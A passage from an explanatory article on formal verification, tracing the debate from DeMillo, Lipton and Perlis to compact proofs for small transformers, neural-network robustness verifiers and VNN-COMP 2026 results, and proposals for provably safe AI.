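The people who raised this concern work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of expertise, just as Anthropic sells the model that wrote the proofs. Evidence from Vempaty and colleagues supports the concern, at least for programs where a language model writes the specification without supervision.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but gains little confidence from hearing that a system is "formally verified". People use the phrase for very different achievements, and systems described this way still have bugs. The phrase could refer to a proof that one harness runs without crashing or to a proof of everything a kernel should do. The title of an earlier Keles essay, *Test, don't (just) verify*, sums up the practical advice.

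The debate over proving programs correct is much older than language models. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that formal verification would not give people the confidence that mathematical proofs do. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, look for mistakes, simplify it and use the result in other work. Proofs about programs are long and dull, so DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis expected that nobody would do this for them.

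DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis were right that nobody would want to read such proofs, since no one will read 600,000 lines about a single program. But a proof checker now does the line-by-line checking. The checkers themselves get the kind of attention the three had in mind, because many people use them, study them and write competing versions.

The 1979 paper also argued that real programs have long, untidy specifications that keep changing, and that no formal proof can show that a specification matches what people informally want. AI has reduced the work of keeping up with changes. In the 123-library project, software can generate a new no-crash statement for each version of a program, and Claude can attempt a new proof. But a proof checker still can't show that the specification matches what people want, because it checks the program only against what they wrote down.

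*The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) revisits the paper because of engineers' recent enthusiasm for verification. One reason Gavran gives is that programmers no longer fully understand the programs AI agents write for them, so they need another way to be sure the code is correct. When people wrote the code, someone had at least thought about each part of it. If AI writes the program, the proof and the specification, a person who wants to know what has been proved should start with the specification, which is usually much shorter than the proof.

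## Can a trained neural network be verified over all its inputs?

A neural network can be verified over all its inputs if it is tiny, or if it has few inputs and the property to prove is simple. For larger image classifiers, tools can often prove that small changes to a given image do not alter the answer. No method can verify a large language model on every prompt it could receive, and for most prompts nobody can write a formula for the right answer.

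### Networks small enough to run on every input

Researchers who study how neural networks work often train tiny ones on simple tasks. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) examines a network that adds two numbers modulo a prime, much as a clock adds hours. With the prime 113, there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, and a computer can run the network on all of them in moments. The researchers also found that the network had learned to place the numbers on a circle and add them there.

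Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a larger case in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each number was one token, the unit a language model reads, so there were 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible input sequences.

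When the researchers ran every four-token sequence, the networks' average accuracy was 99.92 per cent. A network with that accuracy still gets about 13,000 sequences wrong. Four tokens was the longest length they could feasibly test in full. At ten tokens, there would be 1.2 × 10^18 sequences.

### Shorter proofs for a network that people understand

Gross and colleagues then used what they had learned about how the networks work to look for compact proofs, which guarantee a minimum accuracy with far less computation than running a network on every input.

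A transformer assigns each token a share of attention, then combines information from the tokens in those proportions. In these networks, a token got about 3.4 times as much attention as a token 1 lower in value, whatever the last token was. The networks then mostly copied the tokens they attended to, so they usually output the largest one. For the sequence 49, 49, 49, 50, the 50 would get about 53 per cent of the attention.

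One proof uses the fact that the network combines its tokens by a weighted average. Take the sequence 10, 20, 60, 30. Simpler sequences, such as 10, 10, 60, 30 and 20, 20, 60, 30, keep the largest number and the last one but use at most one other value. If the network is correct on all such sequences, it must also be correct on the original. The proof therefore only has to consider combinations of three values instead of four. It also assumes the worst possible order of the tokens, so it does not need to check each order separately.

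Proofs that need less computation avoid even the combinations of three. They find the worst case for each part of the network separately, then assume all the worst cases happen together.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three values | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Treat the parts separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
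| The same, with a cruder way of adding the worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. After that, the guarantee falls quickly. The networks are the same in every row, so a guarantee of 70 per cent means only that the proof cannot rule out a network being wrong 30 per cent of the time.

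The main obstacle is small errors that have no pattern. When Gross and colleagues replaced several of a network's matrices with simpler approximations, each error was small. But proving a bound on the total error means assuming that the errors combine in the worst way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

Later work applied the method to other small networks. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied addition modulo 59, which has 3,481 input pairs. They found that one layer's neurons act like the rectangles used to approximate the area under a curve. This let them bound the layer's error from its weights alone, without running every pair. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports that many of the networks whose proofs gave no useful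 guarantee did not work in the way the researchers had proposed. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of a network, because a better explanation should give a shorter proof or a stronger guarantee.

People had to write these proofs by hand for each type of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate them and tries it on a model with 33 million parameters (adjustable numbers) that writes simple stories. The method uses a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activity in many layers as a combination of a few features. The possible error grows from layer to layer:

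error after this layer ≤ K × error after the previous layer + new error

K is the largest factor by which a layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 in each of ten layers, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to about 10 even if no layer adds any new error. The researchers got a meaningful limit on the error within a single layer, but the limit for the whole model was too weak to guarantee anything.

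### From four tokens to an image or a prompt

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, a common size for pictures of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels with 256 possible values each. That makes 256^784 possible images, a number with 1,889 digits.

GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 2.5 billion two-token prompts and 127 trillion three-token prompts. At the model's maximum length of 1,024 tokens, the number of possible prompts has 4,815 digits. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model may, in the worst case, have to try every prompt, for the same reason that a test of an arbitrary circuit cannot skip any input vector. To avoid this, the verifier needs either a set of prompts with a structure it can reason about or access to the model's internals.

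### Proving that a small change does not matter

Most neural network verification methods analyze the network's internals to try to prove robustness, meaning that no small change to a given input alters the answer. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) recounts that interest in robustness grew after Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that changes too small for people to notice could fool even very accurate image classifiers.

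For an image x0 and a permitted change ε, the property is:

for every x with |x_i − x0_i| ≤ ε at each pixel i, the right label scores higher than every other label

If each pixel of a 28 by 28 image can move up or down by up to two levels, it can take five values. That gives 5^784 possible images, a number with 548 digits.

A small example shows how a tool can cover so many inputs. Suppose a network has one input, x, and two neurons:

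h1 = ReLU(x)

h2 = ReLU(x − 1)

y = h1 − 2 × h2

ReLU, a common function in neural networks, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Let y be the score for a wrong label, and suppose the right label always scores 1.2. The original input is 0.5 and can change by up to 1.5 in either direction, so the input x lies between −1 and 2. The tool has to prove that y stays below 1.2.

The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the lowest and highest value of each neuron. Here h1 lies between 0 and 2, and h2 between 0 and 1. The highest y these limits allow is 2 − 2 × 0 = 2, so the proof fails. But this value is impossible, because h1 is 2 only when x is 2, and h2 is then 1.

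**Tighter relaxations.** A better method remembers that both neurons depend on x. Between −1 and 2, the curve of ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line joining its two ends, so h1 ≤ 2(x + 1)/3. Also, h2 is at least 0 and at least x − 1. Together these give

y ≤ 2(x + 1)/3 − 2 × max(0, x − 1)

The right-hand side is highest at x = 1, where it is 4/3, or about 1.33. This is still above 1.2, but much closer to it than 2 is.

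**Branching.** The tool now splits the problem according to whether the first neuron is active. If x is below 0, both neurons output 0, so y is 0. If x is 0 or more, h1 is exactly x, and the limit becomes x − 2 × max(0, x − 1), which is never above 1. Both cases stay below 1.2, so the property holds for every x in the range.

Many tools use zonotopes instead of straight-line limits. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains that a zonotope describes a set of values as a centre plus adjustable amounts in fixed directions. In the example, x would be 0.5 + 1.5e, where e ranges from −1 to 1. If a later layer subtracts x from itself, the e terms cancel and the result is 0, whereas intervals would give the range −3 to 3. The AI² tool, which Gehr and colleagues introduced in 2018, used zonotopes to prove properties of image classifiers, according to *Probabilistic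 Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026).

### Why some networks are hard to verify

Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons could need up to 2^300. Usually far fewer are needed, because many neurons stay on or stay off throughout a small range of inputs and don't have to be split. A tool can also stop splitting a case as soon as its limits settle the question, much as a SAT solver does.

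In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that looking for a violation of such a property in a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for every network. The problem is this hard because a network can represent any Boolean formula. For example, the clause (a or not b or c) is false only if a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, and the neuron ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 1 in exactly that case. Further neurons can compute a − ReLU(2a − 1), which is zero when a is 0 or 1 and positive when a is between them. If the network adds up all these outputs, the total can be zero only if some assignment makes the formula true. A verifier that was fast for every network could therefore also solve SAT quickly for every formula.

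Verifiers for large networks usually give results that *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes as sound but incomplete. A reported proof is valid, but the tool may give no answer even when the property holds.

### From aircraft to the 2026 competition

The best-known early test case was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. The ten properties to be verified cover whole ranges of these inputs, not just small changes to one example. If each input is a 32-bit number, there are 2^160 combinations, too many to test. The first verification attempts took between seconds and days, and some did not finish.

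Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The tools proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47.

The competition's main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line limits with branching and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the problems, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results varied widely between types of network:

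| Networks | Inputs | Parameters | Problems settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 30 | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
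| VGG16 image classifier | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The control-system problems come closest to verification over all inputs, because each property has to hold throughout the system's permitted range of states. The VGG16 result is less impressive than it looks, because some of its 18 problems allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are much smaller but contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU.

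The people who set the problems often removed the easy ones, so these percentages do not show how often verification succeeds on ordinary images. Figures for complete test sets are more informative. One network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, classified 83.5 per cent of 10,000 test images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved for 66.0 per cent of the images that the answer stayed correct if every colour value changed by up to 2 levels out of 255. It ran out of time on 6.6 per cent, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A similar network trained to withstand changes of 8 levels was right on only 57.2 per cent of the images, with proofs for 35.5 per cent.

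Even if every test image had a proof covering small changes to it, the proofs would cover almost none of the input space. For 28 by 28 greyscale images, 10,000 proofs that each allow every pixel to change by up to two grey levels cover at most about one possible image in 10^1336. Most of the remaining images are meaningless noise, but they also include nearly every photograph or drawing that a user might supply.

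### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers can make mistakes too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer. Another tool gave 955, largely because of a late bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples.

The competition can expose a false proof only if somebody finds a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, although the winner managed only 123. No tool found a counterexample to any of them, so ACT received full marks. Images with easily found counterexamples had been removed from the set, and Ladner and colleagues warn that it may not reveal unsound tools. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other problems, so its 200 proofs need an independent check.

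Many verifiers model a network using exact real numbers, but a computer rounds the result of almost every operation, and different software may round differently. Near the boundary between two labels, rounding can change which label the network gives, so the organisers ran each counterexample on one fixed version of the software. This makes the results repeatable, but a proof about exact numbers may still fail for the rounded network that people use.

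The runner-up, Vibecheck, is a machine-generated program. Two researchers created it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. It settled 3,108 problems and had no recorded wrong answers. These test results are good evidence that the tool is sound, but they do not prove it. The organisers eventually want to require every tool to produce proofs that another program can check, as some SAT solvers already do.

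### Does it help to activate every neuron?

Since most networks are too large to verify completely, researchers have looked for ways to judge how thorough a partial test is. Neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues proposed in 2017, is the share of neurons that become active on at least one test input. It adapts statement coverage, which is of little use for networks because almost any input runs all of a network's code.

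The two-neuron example shows how weak this measure can be. The input x = 2 activates both neurons, so one test achieves full coverage. If the output had to stay below 0.9, that test would pass because the output is 0, but the output at x = 1 is 1, which violates the requirement. Which neurons are active together, and how strongly, matters more than whether each has been active once.

In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues tested neuron coverage as a measure of test quality by generating inputs designed to increase it. Increasing coverage made the tests find fewer defects, look less natural and produce a narrower range of answers from the networks. High coverage is therefore poor evidence that a network works, though low coverage may still reveal a part of the network that the tests never use.

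### What should the proof say?

A robustness proof does not establish which label is right, so a person has to supply that. If the network labels a stop sign as a tree, a tool may correctly prove that it will still do so after any small change to the image. Robustness also cannot hold for every possible image. Someone could turn a picture of a 3 into a picture of an 8 by changing one pixel by one level at a time, and a network that labels both pictures correctly has to change its label at some step.

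According to Galois, a formal methods company, a more general specification is hard to write because nobody has a formula for identifying which arrangements of pixels show a stop sign. People use machine learning for such tasks because they cannot write down the rule. If they could, an ordinary program might be enough.

Verification is harder for language, because no formula defines a correct answer to "What caused the First World War?" or a good summary of a report. Even "a small change to the input" is hard to define, since adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence while a complete rewording may preserve it.

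Researchers can instead verify a network over a limited region of its inputs, as they did for the sentence classifiers in the competition. One of these classifiers recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The researchers produced rewordings of each sentence, used a language model to turn them into lists of 30 numbers, and found the smallest box that contained all the lists. The verifier had to prove that the classifier gave the same answer throughout the box. The winning verifier proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in 662. But a counterexample may not correspond to any real sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside the box. The proof also does not cover the much larger language model that produced the numbers.

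Researchers have verified only narrow properties of language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves limits on how attention behaves in the first two layers of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) under small changes to a handful of sample inputs. These results concern the model's internal workings, so they do not establish that its answers are true or safe.

### Could AI systems be proved safe?

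Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that powerful AI needs mathematical guarantees despite these difficulties. A very capable system might find any weakness that testing had missed, but even it could not make a false theorem true. People would not have to trust the AI that finds a proof, because a simple program can check the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed hardware that runs software only if it comes with a proof that it meets agreed rules.

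*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general plan with three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof. The guarantee could be a limit on the probability of harm, so it doesn't have to rule out every failure. Gross and colleagues cite this work as one motivation for compact proofs.

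Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to symbols, while the most serious dangers from AI are in the physical world. A proof that a new molecule will never harm anyone would need an accurate model of the human body, which nobody has, and detailed measurements of the starting conditions, which are often impossible to get. Dickson doubted that AI would improve such models in time to help. A guarantee about a machine can also lapse as parts wear out or someone tampers with it, so people would have to keep inspecting it.

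Supporters can reply that a useful model does not have to be exact. Engineers design a bridge for winds stronger than any they expect, without predicting every gust. Similarly, a proof could show that a drone stays out of a forbidden area as long as the wind is below a stated speed, and the drone could land if a sensor detects stronger wind. This works well for a drone because a few measurable quantities decide the outcome. It is much less convincing for an AI system that persuades people or designs organisms, because nobody knows which quantities to limit.

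Another reply is that capable AI makes it easier for attackers to find the rare inputs that testers missed, which strengthens the case for proving software correct. The 2026 proofs about existing libraries also suggest that Dickson was too pessimistic about AI for software. But they are no evidence that AI can supply accurate models of biology or human behaviour, and Dickson's main objection still applies in those fields.

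Tegmark has since suggested a way to avoid verifying large networks. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, he proposes using them to discover knowledge and algorithms, then having them express what they have learned as ordinary, formally verified code, which people would deploy instead of the network. He conjectures that more intelligent systems will be able to express a larger share of what they know this way.

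AlphaDev already worked somewhat like this, since people use its sorting routines, not the network that found them. The network that adds modulo 113 is a simpler case, because one line of code can replace it. Sorting and modular addition both have exact specifications. A program that recognises stop signs might be easier to read than a network, but the verifier would still need a definition of a stop sign.
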